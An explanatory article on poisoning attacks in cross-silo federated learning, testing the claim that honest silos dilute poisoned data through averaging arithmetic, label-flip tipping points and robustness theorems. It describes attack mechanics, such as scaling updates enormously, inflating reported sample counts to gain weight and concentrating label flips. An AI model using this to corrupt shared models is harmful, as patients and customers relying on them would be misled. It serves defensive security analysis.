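# Dilution of poisoned data in cross-silo federated learning

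## Cross-silo federated learning, poisoning and the dilution claim

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners keep to themselves. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server, which coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile phones, which hold photos and typed messages too private to copy to a data centre. Hospitals and banks have a similar problem because confidentiality rules often keep them from pooling their records. Federated learning among organisations like these is called cross-silo. Each organisation is a silo, and its users are the patients, customers or accounts whose data it collects. *Cross-Silo Federated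 Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives examples from medicine and finance: the company Owkin trains drug-discovery models with pharmaceutical firms, and the Chinese bank WeBank analyses data with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

The server never sees the records, so it cannot check whether someone has tampered with them. Researchers call such tampering poisoning, and much of the literature treats federated learning as highly vulnerable to it. But Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that poisoned data have practically no effect in cross-silo training, because the honest silos, and the honest users inside each silo, far outweigh the compromised ones. This effect can be called dilution, since a poisoned contribution moves an average less as more honest contributions are added.

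### One round of training

Cross-silo training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current shared model to every silo. In the first round this is a model with random parameters.
2. Each silo trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the parameters, each one lowering the error on a batch of examples.
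3. Each silo subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update, and the silo sends this to the server.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model, which is then ready for the next round.

Training ends when the model stops improving or after a fixed number of rounds. In symbols, the fourth step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\Delta_i , \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1,$$

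where $\theta_t$ stands for the shared model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_i$ for the update from silo $i$, $N$ for the number of silos and $w_i$ for the weight the server gives to silo $i$. (Some systems also multiply the average by a learning rate, a number that sets how far the model moves in each round.)

Equal weights give each of the $N$ silos a weight of $w_i = 1/N$. Size weights, which McMahan and colleagues used, are proportional to each silo's data, so $w_i = n_i/n$, where silo $i$ holds $n_i$ of the federation's $n$ samples. If three hospitals hold 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 records, the smallest contributes 5% of the average under size weights and 33% under equal weights. Equal weights therefore give an attacker inside that hospital correspondingly more influence over the average.

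Averaging the parameters of neural networks works badly when the networks start from different random values. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When both networks started from the same parameters, the averaged network had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The first step of each round provides this common starting point.

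Size weights also help to explain why dilution sounds plausible. If each silo takes a single step of gradient descent on all its data, the weighted average of the updates is exactly the step that one computer would take on the pooled data, so a poisoned record counts for no more than it would in one large central dataset. Real silos take many steps before they send an update to the server, so the match is only approximate.

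Researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules, which replace the server's mean to remove or weaken suspicious updates, but software developers have mostly not adopted them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms and simulators. All 14 offer plain averaging, a mean with no filter against bad updates, and only three come with a defence against poisoning. Many federations therefore have no other defence if dilution fails under plain averaging.

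### Silos and phones

The original setting, with phones as clients, is now called cross-device federated learning. In their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and dozens of colleagues (2019) contrasted it with the cross-silo setting as follows.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | hospitals, banks and other organisations | phones and other small devices |
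| Typical number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Clients in one round | all or most of them | 50 to 5,000 |
| Clients that drop out of a round | few | 5% or more |
| Rounds open to an attacker with one client | potentially every round | perhaps only one |

The last row matters most for poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied phones as well as silos, and attributed cross-device training's resistance to poisoning to the random choice of clients. In their largest simulation, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so an attacker who controlled 0.01% of them would have a client in about one round in 200. Silos lack this protection because a compromised silo takes part in every round. Any resistance has to come from somewhere else, and dilution is the proposed source.

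A phone client usually holds one person's data, while a hospital client holds the data of thousands. An attacker can therefore corrupt a few patients' records without touching the rest of the hospital's data. The clean records in that silo can then dilute the effect of the poisoned ones, and averaging across silos can dilute it further.

Definitions of the cross-silo setting agree on a minimum of two clients but differ slightly on how many are typical. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives a range of two to a hundred, as does the 2019 survey. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives the usual number as "dozens or hundreds". The difference matters when an argument depends on there being many honest silos.

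### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage. It helps to distinguish what the attacker tampers with from the attacker's goal.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a silo's training data, and the silo then follows the training procedure as specified. For example, someone with access to a hospital's records relabels malignant tumours as benign, and the hospital trains on them, unaware of the change. In model poisoning, the attacker replaces the silo's update with one of their choosing, for example by breaking into the hospital's training computer and sending different numbers.

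Data poisoning also changes the update, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning. They conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a small example of why it should be. A neural network may contain a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever the training data. An attacker who writes the update directly can choose any value. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack on plain averaging multiplies a harmful update by an enormous constant such as $10^{20}$.

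An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs, which would make a tumour classifier less reliable for every patient. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on particular inputs, so that the classifier misses one rare type of tumour, for example, but keeps its overall accuracy. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only with the attacker's trigger. For example, the classifier might call any scan with a small mark in the corner healthy and handle all other scans normally. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" for the same class of attacks, while Shejwalkar and colleagues separate them. A test of overall accuracy can miss both targeted and backdoor attacks.

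### What the dilution claim says

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered an attacker who controls a small percentage of all users in a federation. The compromised users may be together in a few silos (concentrated placement), or the attacker may distribute them evenly over all silos (spread placement). In their example, there are 50 silos of up to 50 users each, with 50 compromised users in total. Under concentrated placement, one silo contains only compromised users and the other 49 are clean, while under spread placement every silo has one compromised user.

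For concentrated placement, they argue that "very large numbers of benign silos" cancel out the few compromised ones. For spread placement, they argue that "very large numbers of benign users in each silo" outweigh the few bad ones before the silo's update reaches the server. They tested both placements and concluded that state-of-the-art data poisoning has "no impact" on production cross-silo learning, even under plain averaging.

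"Very large" is an odd description of the number of silos, since the same authors say a cross-silo federation has between 2 and 100 members. In a federation of two with equal weights, the honest silo does not outweigh the compromised one. The phrase fits users much better, since a bank or hospital may well have many thousands of them. Evidence for dilution among users is therefore not automatically evidence for dilution among silos, and the two halves of the claim need separate treatment.

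The claim is also limited to untargeted data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose untargeted attacks because these can affect every client and because a modest loss of accuracy is hard to notice. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy, for example, may never learn that 85% was possible. The claim does not cover backdoors or other targeted attacks, and they note in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even where state-of-the-art defences are in place.

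They set model poisoning aside by argument, without running a cross-silo experiment. To poison updates throughout training, an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there undetected. Professionals maintain these organisations' software, and contracts bind the members of the federation to one another. A member that cheated would risk a breach of contract, and one that hacked another would risk prosecution. Large data breaches do happen, but the authors regard them as short-lived thefts of information that leave the infrastructure unchanged. This is a reasonable argument that the attack is unlikely, but it gives no reason to think that dilution would contain the attack if it happened.

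The analysis also depends on two smaller assumptions. The first is that every silo collects data from the same number of users, so the analysis doesn't cover the case of one dominant silo. The second, which favours the attacker, is that silos train on whatever their users supply without inspecting it. A silo that removed mislabelled records would still face clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the samples but leaves the labels correct. The authors left those attacks to future work.

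### Reception, and the older belief

In their survey of the cross-silo setting, Huang and colleagues call security "a less major issue" than in cross-device training. They argue that adversaries are less likely to compromise an organisation than a phone, and that experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoning has only a minor impact on cross-silo training. But the survey's definition of poisoning includes both data and model poisoning, while the cross-silo experiments tested only data poisoning. A reader could easily conclude that someone had tested model poisoning on silos and found it harmless.

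*BadSampler* (2024), a paper on a new poisoning attack, has a table of attack conditions much like the one in *Back to the Drawing Board*, but with different numbers. Its range for cross-silo training is 2 to 10 silos, where the earlier table has 2 to 100, and it allows data poisoning by up to 10% of clients, where the earlier limit was 0.1%. In a federation of ten or fewer silos, one compromised silo is at least 10% of the members.

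Chen and colleagues recently supported the wider complaint that researchers test poisoning under conditions that favor the attacker too much. Their argument does not apply very well to silos, because they studied only cross-device training and part of their case rests on the random choice of clients. If the server picks 10% of clients per round, a given client has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row, while a silo that joins every round is certain to take part in all five.

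An older, opposing belief is that one bad client is enough to ruin an average. Its best-known source is a theorem by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They proved that no weighted average can tolerate even one "Byzantine" worker, which may send any values, because that worker can choose its vector to offset all the others. Avent and colleagues wrote in a survey that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among phones "but could have enormous impact in cross-silo federated settings". Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage co-wrote both that survey and *Back to the Drawing Board*. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, still describe plain averaging as vulnerable to deceitful updates.

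Shejwalkar and colleagues call the older belief incorrect for production cross-device training, where the server seldom selects a compromised client. They also report that once a server using plain averaging does select a client that poisons the model directly, the shared model learns nothing further, as the theorem would lead one to expect. The dilution claim for silos is also consistent with the theorem, because it concerns a weaker attacker. A silo with poisoned data sends only the update that normal training produces from that data, whereas a Byzantine worker may send any vector. The disagreement is over how much harm such an update can still do, especially in a federation of five members rather than fifty, and how safe it is to assume that no silo will ever send anything worse.

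## The arithmetic of dilution across silos and within a silo

A little algebra is enough to check both halves of the dilution argument.

### One bad silo among many

Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$, and suppose that every silo's loss is a parabola,

$$F_i(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - e_i)^2 ,$$

where $e_i$ is the value that best fits silo $i$'s data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, used the same model, with vectors instead of single numbers, to study averaging among honest clients. Let $N-1$ honest silos have their optimum at 0, and let an attacker corrupt the last silo's data so that its optimum moves to $A$.

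In each round, every silo starts from the shared $\theta$ and takes the same number of gradient steps. Each step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the silo's own optimum, so the update is $\Delta_i = c\,(e_i - \theta)$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the server's average update is $c\,(A/N - \theta)$, so the shared model stops moving at $\theta = A/N$. The honest silos, whose loss would have been zero, now have a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(A/N)^2$.

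With $A = 10$ and 50 silos, the shift is 0.2 and the loss is 0.02. With 5 silos, the shift is 2 and the loss is also 2, a hundred times as much. With 2 silos, the loss is 12.5, a quarter of what the honest silo would have if it adopted the attacker's model. So dilution is strong at the upper end of the cross-silo range but weak at the lower end.

Averaged over the honest silos, the loss rises with the square of the shift because the parabola is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift adds almost nothing. The loss for a single silo can rise much more. Suppose that the honest optima differ and average to zero. A shift of $\delta$ then raises the loss of the silo with optimum $e_j$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 - \delta e_j$. For $\delta = 0.2$ and $e_j = -1$, the increase is 0.22, eleven times the average. Silos on the other side of zero gain from the shift, and the gains and losses largely cancel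 in the average. One hospital's patients can therefore end up with a clearly worse model while the federation's overall score hardly changes.

All of this assumes that $A$ stays the same as $N$ grows. An attacker who can send any update can make it $N$ times as large to cancel the division by $N$, as the theorem by Blanchard and colleagues implies. An attacker limited to poisoned data can move the optimum only as far as such data allows, and general error bounds depend on that distance.

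### Equal weights and size weights

If the compromised silo has weight $w$ instead of $1/N$, the shift is $wA$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2A^2$. Weighting silos by size therefore helps when the attacker is in a small silo and hurts when the attacker is in a large one. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models on three collections of medical data, each divided among the four to six hospitals or regions where the records originated. In the collection of skin images, the largest of six centres holds 53.4% of the training data and the smallest holds 1.9%. Equal weighting would give each centre a weight of 16.7%. By the formula, switching from equal weights to size weights multiplies the loss from an attack at the largest centre by about 10 and divides the loss from an attack at the smallest by about 77.

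When a large hospital turns malicious, the federation loses that hospital's honest data and also suffers the attack. To separate the two effects, Malkani trained each model a second time without the hospital and counted only the further drop in accuracy as attack damage. Under plain averaging, the damage was as follows, in points of each task's accuracy measure.

| Attacker | Share of the data | Damage, equal weights | Damage, size weights |
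|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart disease, 4 hospitals) | 40.9% | 7.2 | 15.7 |
| Northeast (breast cancer, 6 regions) | 28.6% | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest centre (skin images, 6 centres) | 53.4% | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| Two centres, neither the largest (skin images) | 18.6% on average | 15.4 | 9.2 |

The effects go in the direction the arithmetic predicts, including the reversal in the last row, where the attackers hold less data than their number would suggest. They are much smaller than a factor of 10, but accuracy and loss are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to change by the same factor. Most of the attacks behind these figures overwrite the silo's update instead of corrupting its data, so the table is evidence about weights and does not measure the harm from data poisoning.

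A federation that chooses equal weights to guard against its largest member loses some accuracy when nobody attacks. With no attacker, switching from equal to size weights raised Malkani's average score by 3.4 points on the heart data and 5.2 on the skin images, probably because larger hospitals compute less noisy updates.

### Bad users inside a silo

Now suppose that the attacker controls some of a silo's users rather than the silo. Let the compromised share of users be $a$. An honest user supplies a normal number of samples, and a compromised user supplies $r$ times as many, all poisoned. For every honest user's worth of data there are then $ar$ units of poison and $1-a$ units of clean data, averaged over all users, so the poison share is

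$$s = \frac{ar}{1 - a + ar}.$$

| Samples per compromised user, relative to normal | Poison share at $a$ = 0.1% | Poison share at $a$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 1$ | 0.1% | 1% |
| $r = 10$ | 1% | 9% |
| $r = 100$ | 9% | 50% |

When the shares are small, $s$ is close to $ar$, so it makes little difference whether the attacker recruits ten times as many users or has each one contribute ten times as much data. Poisoned data makes up half of the silo's data when $r = (1-a)/a$. Each compromised user must then contribute 99 times the normal amount if 1% of users are compromised, and 999 times if 0.1% are.

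A factor of 100 is the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. Their attacker pools the data of all compromised users, adds random noise to make new samples, and flips the labels. Whether a real user could contribute that many samples depends on the silo. A bank customer can make many small transfers, but a patient is unlikely to have a hundred times the usual number of scans. Capping the number of samples each user contributes would bring $r$ back towards 1.

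### The example of 50 silos

The same formula applies to the example Shejwalkar and colleagues use to explain placement, which has 50 silos of 50 users each and 50 compromised users in total. They do not work out the poison shares, so the calculation that follows is not theirs, though it uses their factor of $r = 100$.

Under spread placement, each silo has one compromised user, who supplies 100 units of data, and 49 honest users, who supply one unit each. The poison share is therefore 100/149, or 67%, in every silo. Averaging across silos doesn't dilute the poison, because all 50 updates come from data with the same poison share.

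Under concentrated placement, one silo holds 5,000 units of poison, and the other 49 hold 2,450 clean units between them. If all silos are weighted equally, the poisoned silo gets 2% of the weight in the average. Weighting by size raises its share to 5,000/7,450, or 67% again.

In this example, 2% of users are compromised, twenty times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. If each silo had 1,000 users instead of 50, the same 50 compromised users would be 0.1% of the total, and the poisoned part of the average would be much smaller.

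| | Spread, either weights | Concentrated, equal weights | Concentrated, size weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 users per silo (2% compromised) | 67% | 2% | 67% |
| 1,000 users per silo (0.1% compromised) | 9% | 1.7% | 9% |

When silos are weighted by size, every sample counts equally, so the total weight of the poisoned data doesn't depend on which silos hold it. When $N$ silos are weighted equally, an attacker whose compromised users are all in one silo controls at most $1/N$ of the average, however much data those users produce. This limit is 2% with 50 silos but 20% with 5, so it gives much weaker protection when there are few silos.

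Both the fraction of bad silos and the fraction of bad data should be kept small. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) gives a similar condition for a robust alternative to the mean. When clients hold unequal amounts of data, its analysis measures the attack by the larger of the two fractions.

### The majority effect

If an attacker poisons 9% of the data by flipping labels, accuracy may hardly fall at all, so the poison share can't be read as the number of percentage points of accuracy lost.

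Consider a flexible classifier, meaning one that can fit any pattern if it has enough data. At each kind of input it can learn how often each label occurs, and its best prediction is the most common one. The attacker changes that prediction only by changing which label is most common. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, give a short proof for two classes. Let $p$ be the fraction of positive labels among similar inputs and $q = 1-p$ the fraction of negative ones. If each label flips with probability $\eta$, the new fractions are $p' = (1-\eta)p + \eta q$ and $q' = (1-\eta)q + \eta p$, so

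$$p' - q' = (1 - 2\eta)(p - q).$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the difference shrinks but keeps its sign, and the best prediction stays the same.

Suppose that 90 of 100 similar scans are labeled "malignant". If 30% of all labels are flipped, about 66 scans still have that label. At 45%, about 54 do. At 55%, only about 46 do, and the classifier's best prediction becomes "benign". If the flip rate is the same everywhere, the majority label changes at the same rate for every input, so accuracy can stay flat over a wide range of flip rates and then collapse. With limited data, the decline begins a little earlier because a small sample can easily reverse a majority of 54 to 46.

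With more than two classes, the tipping point depends on where the flipped labels go. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when flips are spread evenly over all the wrong classes, a suitable neural network still approaches the best possible accuracy as its data grow, provided the flip rate is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes, or 90% for ten classes. The paper's image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, lost accuracy only slowly up to about that rate. But if all the flips from one class go to the same wrong class, the limit is again one half, however many classes there are. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that flips spread over $k$ wrong classes have a tipping point of $k/(k+1)$. Its experiments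 with small networks trained on artificial data showed the same sudden drops.

The lower limit is the relevant one here because one of the attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested always changes a given label to the same wrong label. On their character-recognition task, which has 62 classes, random flips would have to change about 98% of labels before the correct label stopped being the most common, but these fixed flips need to change only more than 50%.

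This makes the claim about users much more plausible than dilution alone would. If 0.1% of users are compromised and each has a hundred times the normal amount of data, the poison share is 9%, which is far below the tipping point. Even 30% might do little. But the 67% share in the 50-user example is well above the tipping point, and the 50% share in the earlier table is right at it.

The protection is weaker for a rigid model. A linear classifier draws one straight boundary through all the data, so wrong labels in one place can move the boundary somewhere else. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained several classifiers on 8,000 handwritten digits and flipped 20% of the labels at random. The flexible random forest lost less than one point of accuracy, while the linear logistic regression lost seven points. Small federations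 may well prefer simple models. Malkani's heart-disease model, for instance, was a logistic regression trained on fewer than 500 patients.

An attacker can also flip labels in one direction only. Suppose that 65% of the scans of a certain kind are malignant, and the attacker relabels 30% of the malignant ones as benign. Only 45.5% of the scans are then labeled malignant, so the prediction changes to benign, although fewer than a fifth of the labels are wrong. The same attack would not change the prediction for unambiguous scans, so the damage grows gradually, starting with the ambiguous ones.

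More generally, the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they are the majority among similar samples. Oyen and colleagues found that flips concentrated far from the true boundaries between classes, where honest labels are least ambiguous, caused significant harm when only 10% or 20% of all labels were wrong. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each of which held the images of a single digit, and then added malicious clients that held 1s labelled as 7s. The final model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one malicious client and 96.2% with two. The two attackers were only a sixth of the clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client that had any 1s. Classification of the other nine digits barely suffered. A backdoor is the extreme case, because no honest sample carries the trigger,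 so every sample that does has the attacker's label.

A well-informed attacker may need even fewer flips. According to *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), altering 5% of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable if the attacker chooses them by their effect on the gradient. This attacker has to know the gradients, though, while the data poisoner in *Back to the Drawing Board* cannot see the shared model. The result is a reason not to treat one half as a guarantee, but it doesn't directly contradict the dilution claim.

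### More data, longer updates

The amount of data in a silo also affects how far its model moves before the silo sends an update. A silo usually makes a fixed number of passes, called epochs, through its data each round. With $n_i$ samples, $E$ epochs and batches of $B$ samples, it takes about $En_i/B$ steps. On their character-recognition task, Shejwalkar and colleagues used five epochs and batches of ten, so a client with 20 samples takes 10 steps and one with 2,000 takes 1,000.

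Wang and colleagues proved that in the parabola model, with equal weights and a very small learning rate, the shared model settles at an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of steps. Under size weights, the data count twice, once through the official weight and once through the steps. In the 50-silo example with concentrated placement, the poisoned silo has 100 times as much data as a clean one. Under equal weights, its real influence would be 100/149, or 67%, although its official weight is 2%. Under size weights, its real influence would be 99.5%.

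Those figures are an upper limit, because the updates cannot keep growing forever. Once a silo has reached its own optimum, further steps do nothing. If a clean silo covers a fraction $c$ of the distance to its optimum in one round, and the poisoned silo covers $c_p = 1-(1-c)^{100}$ because it takes 100 times as many steps, the shared model settles at

$$\theta = \frac{c_p}{c_p + 49c}\,A$$

under equal weights. The factor in front of $A$ is the poisoned silo's real influence. Under size weights, $100\,c_p$ replaces $c_p$ in both places.

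| Distance a clean silo covers per round | Poisoned silo's influence, equal weights | Poisoned silo's influence, size weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 95% |
| 50% | 4% | 80% |
| 99% | 2% | 67% |

The $A/N$ result therefore holds only if all silos have equal weights and either take about the same number of steps or train for so long in each round that extra steps no longer matter.

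Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the same tendency in a neural network, whose loss is not a parabola. As they increased the amount of label-flipped data on the character-recognition task, the update became steadily longer and the model it produced had a steadily higher loss. They based their data-poisoning attack against plain averaging on this observation. Factors other than the amount of data also affect an update, however. In Malkani's heart data, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, had the updates furthest from the others.

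A federation can remove the effect of extra steps by giving every silo the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues propose dividing each update by the number of steps that produced it, which has a similar effect without making fast silos wait for slow ones. Each silo then counts according to its official weight, as in the original calculation.

### Sample counts that nobody checks

Size weights depend on sample counts that the server cannot easily verify. Fung and colleagues point out that a client can inflate its count by generating more data or cloning the data it has. An ordinary user can also inflate a client's count. If a bank customer's mislabelled records enter the database a hundred times, the bank will report a larger total in good faith and receive more weight for it.

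A dishonest silo can overstate its sample count. If it holds $n_i$ of the federation's $n$ samples and reports $k$ times as many, its weight rises from $n_i/n$ to $kn_i/(n + (k-1)n_i)$. A hospital with 5% of the records that reports ten times its true count would have 34% of the weight in the average. Misreporting the count goes beyond data poisoning, but it takes far less skill than designing a harmful update.

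False data counts can do damage even without poison. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on genuine data with ten clients per round, one of which reported three times its true amount of data. Accuracy under plain averaging fell by 2.58%. The clients' data differed considerably, so giving one client too much weight skewed the shared model towards that client's data. Weighting silos equally makes a false count useless, but a silo could still enlarge its update by cloning records unless the federation also fixed the number of local steps.

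## Theorems on how much damage bounded poisoning can do

The parabola model gives exact answers, but only for one very simple loss. Several theorems bound the damage from poisoned data for much more general losses. Each assumes a limit on the attacker, on the differences between honest silos, or both, and some do not apply to plain averaging.

### Plain averaging with wrong labels

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved a limit for plain averaging with equal weights when some silos train on wrong labels. Let $\delta$ be the share of silos with poisoned labels, $F_i$ the loss of honest silo $i$, $\tilde F_j$ the loss of poisoned silo $j$, and $F$ the average loss of the honest silos. The gradient $\nabla F$ is the vector of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. The result rests on two constants,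 $\xi$ and $A$, which must satisfy

$$\|\nabla F_i(\theta) - \nabla F(\theta)\| \le \xi \quad \text{for every honest silo } i,$$

$$\|\nabla \tilde F_j(\theta) - \nabla F(\theta)\| \le A \quad \text{for every poisoned silo } j,$$

whatever the parameters $\theta$. So $\xi$ measures heterogeneity, as the greatest distance between any honest silo's gradient and the honest average, and $A$ is the same distance for the poisoned silos. In the parabola model the honest gradient is $\theta$ and the poisoned one is $\theta - A$, so $A$ means the same thing in both places. The remaining assumptions are standard: the loss has a minimum value, its slope changes smoothly, and the random choice of training samples adds only limited noise.

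A short calculation shows why plain averaging copes. If $\bar g$ is the average of the honest gradients, the mean of all $N$ gradients differs from it by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \text{ poisoned}} (\tilde g_j - \bar g).$$

The sum on the right has $\delta N$ terms, none longer than $A$, so the error is at most $\delta A$. As long as the honest gradient is longer than this, small steps still lower the honest loss. Progress can stop once the two are about the same length, which leaves a squared gradient of order $\delta^2A^2$. The full theorem also handles the noise, and gives

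$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; 15\,\delta^2A^2 + (\text{terms that vanish as } T \text{ grows})$$

after $T$ rounds. In the parabola model the squared gradient ends up at exactly $\delta^2A^2$, so the 15 probably owes more to the method of proof than to the attack.

A small gradient means only that training has nearly reached a flat place in the loss, where a neural network could still perform poorly. The theorem assumes that every silo has the same number of samples and sends one gradient per round, smoothed over earlier rounds, so it leaves out the extra influence of a silo that takes more local steps. Unequal weights are easier to handle because the poisoned silos' total weight replaces $\delta$ in the calculation.

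### Why wrong labels can pull only so far

The bound is useful only if $A$ is finite. Peng and colleagues prove that it is for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. The model gives each class $k$ a probability $p_k$. For a sample with features $a$ and label $b$, the gradient with respect to the parameters of class $k$ is

$$-a\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{b=k\} - p_k\big),$$

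where $\mathbf{1}\{b=k\}$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The label appears only inside the bracket, and the bracket always lies between $-1$ and 1. It follows that the sample's whole gradient is never longer than $2\|a\|$, whichever label the attacker chooses. A silo's gradient is an average over its samples, so it has a limit too, even if the attacker flips every label. If no feature is negative, as with pixel brightness, $A$ is at most $2\sqrt{K}$ times the length of the longest average feature vector in any silo, where $K$ is the number of classes.

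This argument fails if the attacker can also change the features. Someone who enters a brightness of one million makes $a$ enormous, and therefore $A$ too. A silo that rejects impossible values would restore the limit, although $A$ might still be large. Peng and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured $A$ during training and found that it stayed bounded.

### What robust rules lose when silos differ

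A robust aggregation rule has to limit the influence of suspicious updates, but updates from an honest silo with unusual patients can look suspicious too. Peng and colleagues call a rule $\rho$-robust if its output is always at most $\rho$ times as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update is. Under such a rule, the heterogeneity of the honest silos replaces the attacker's strength in the bound on the squared gradient, which becomes $15\rho^2\xi^2$ instead of $15\delta^2A^2$.

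A robust rule can have a larger worst-case error than plain averaging. Suppose five silos send the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and one silo is poisoned. If it is the silo that sent 1, the honest silos all sent 0, so by the definition a robust rule must return exactly 0. If it is one of the others, the honest average is 0.25, but the rule still returns 0 because it receives the same five numbers, so its error is 0.25. Plain averaging returns 0.2 in both cases, with errors of 0.2 and 0.05.

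The same reasoning with other numbers shows that $\rho$ must be at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of the silos are poisoned, and that no robust rule of this kind exists once half of them are. A federation of two silos, one of them poisoned, therefore has no such rule. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) had already found that existing robust rules can fail to converge on heterogeneous data even without an attack.

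Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Whatever method the server uses, if it has no way of knowing which silos are poisoned, there are cases in which the squared gradient stays at or above

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2).$$

The proof again uses two cases that look identical to the server. The correct gradients in the two cases differ by $\delta\min(A,\xi)$, so any gradient the server outputs is wrong by at least half that amount in one of them. A server with outside information, such as an audit of one hospital's records, could achieve a smaller error.

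If $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the lower bound is $\delta^2A^2/8$ and plain averaging guarantees at most $15\delta^2A^2$. Plain averaging is then "order-optimal", which means that no method can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor. That factor is 120, so one rule could still beat another by a wide margin in practice.

Peng and colleagues compare plain averaging with three robust rules for the case where $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops one highest and one lowest value per poisoned silo and averages the rest. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the current average. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the right answer and shortens any update that lies too far from it. The last two columns below are calculated from the detailed bounds for one poisoned silo and $A = \xi$, in units of $15\xi^2$.

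| Rule | Order of the error | 1 of 50 silos poisoned | 1 of 5 silos poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.0018 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | 0.48 | 4.8 |

The trimmed mean's figures are much worse than its formula suggests because the formula omits a factor that can be as large as the number of honest silos. All the figures are guarantees, so a rule may do much better than its row shows. But the guarantees for the robust rules weaken quickly in small federations. FABA has no guarantee when one silo in three is poisoned, whereas the bound for plain averaging holds for any poisoned share below 100%.

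Whether $A$ and $\xi$ are similar depends on the data. Peng and colleagues prove that they are of the same order in softmax regression if each honest silo holds a single class that no other honest silo has and feature vectors are about equally long everywhere. With ten classes and nine honest silos, the proof allows $A$ to be almost eight times $\xi$, but the two were close in their measurements. At the other extreme, where all the hospitals see much the same patients, $\xi$ is near zero and a good robust rule removes nearly all of the attack's effect, while plain averaging still leaves an error of order $\delta^2A^2$.

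The bound for plain averaging doesn't contain $\xi$, so the method does not become more accurate as silos grow more different. It becomes optimal because heterogeneity makes the task harder for every other method, and its error can still be large even when it is optimal.

Shejwalkar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about plain averaging through experiments. Peng and colleagues point out that those experiments poisoned less than 0.1% of the participants and had no accompanying theory, whereas their own experiments include cases where 10% or more of the participants are poisoned.

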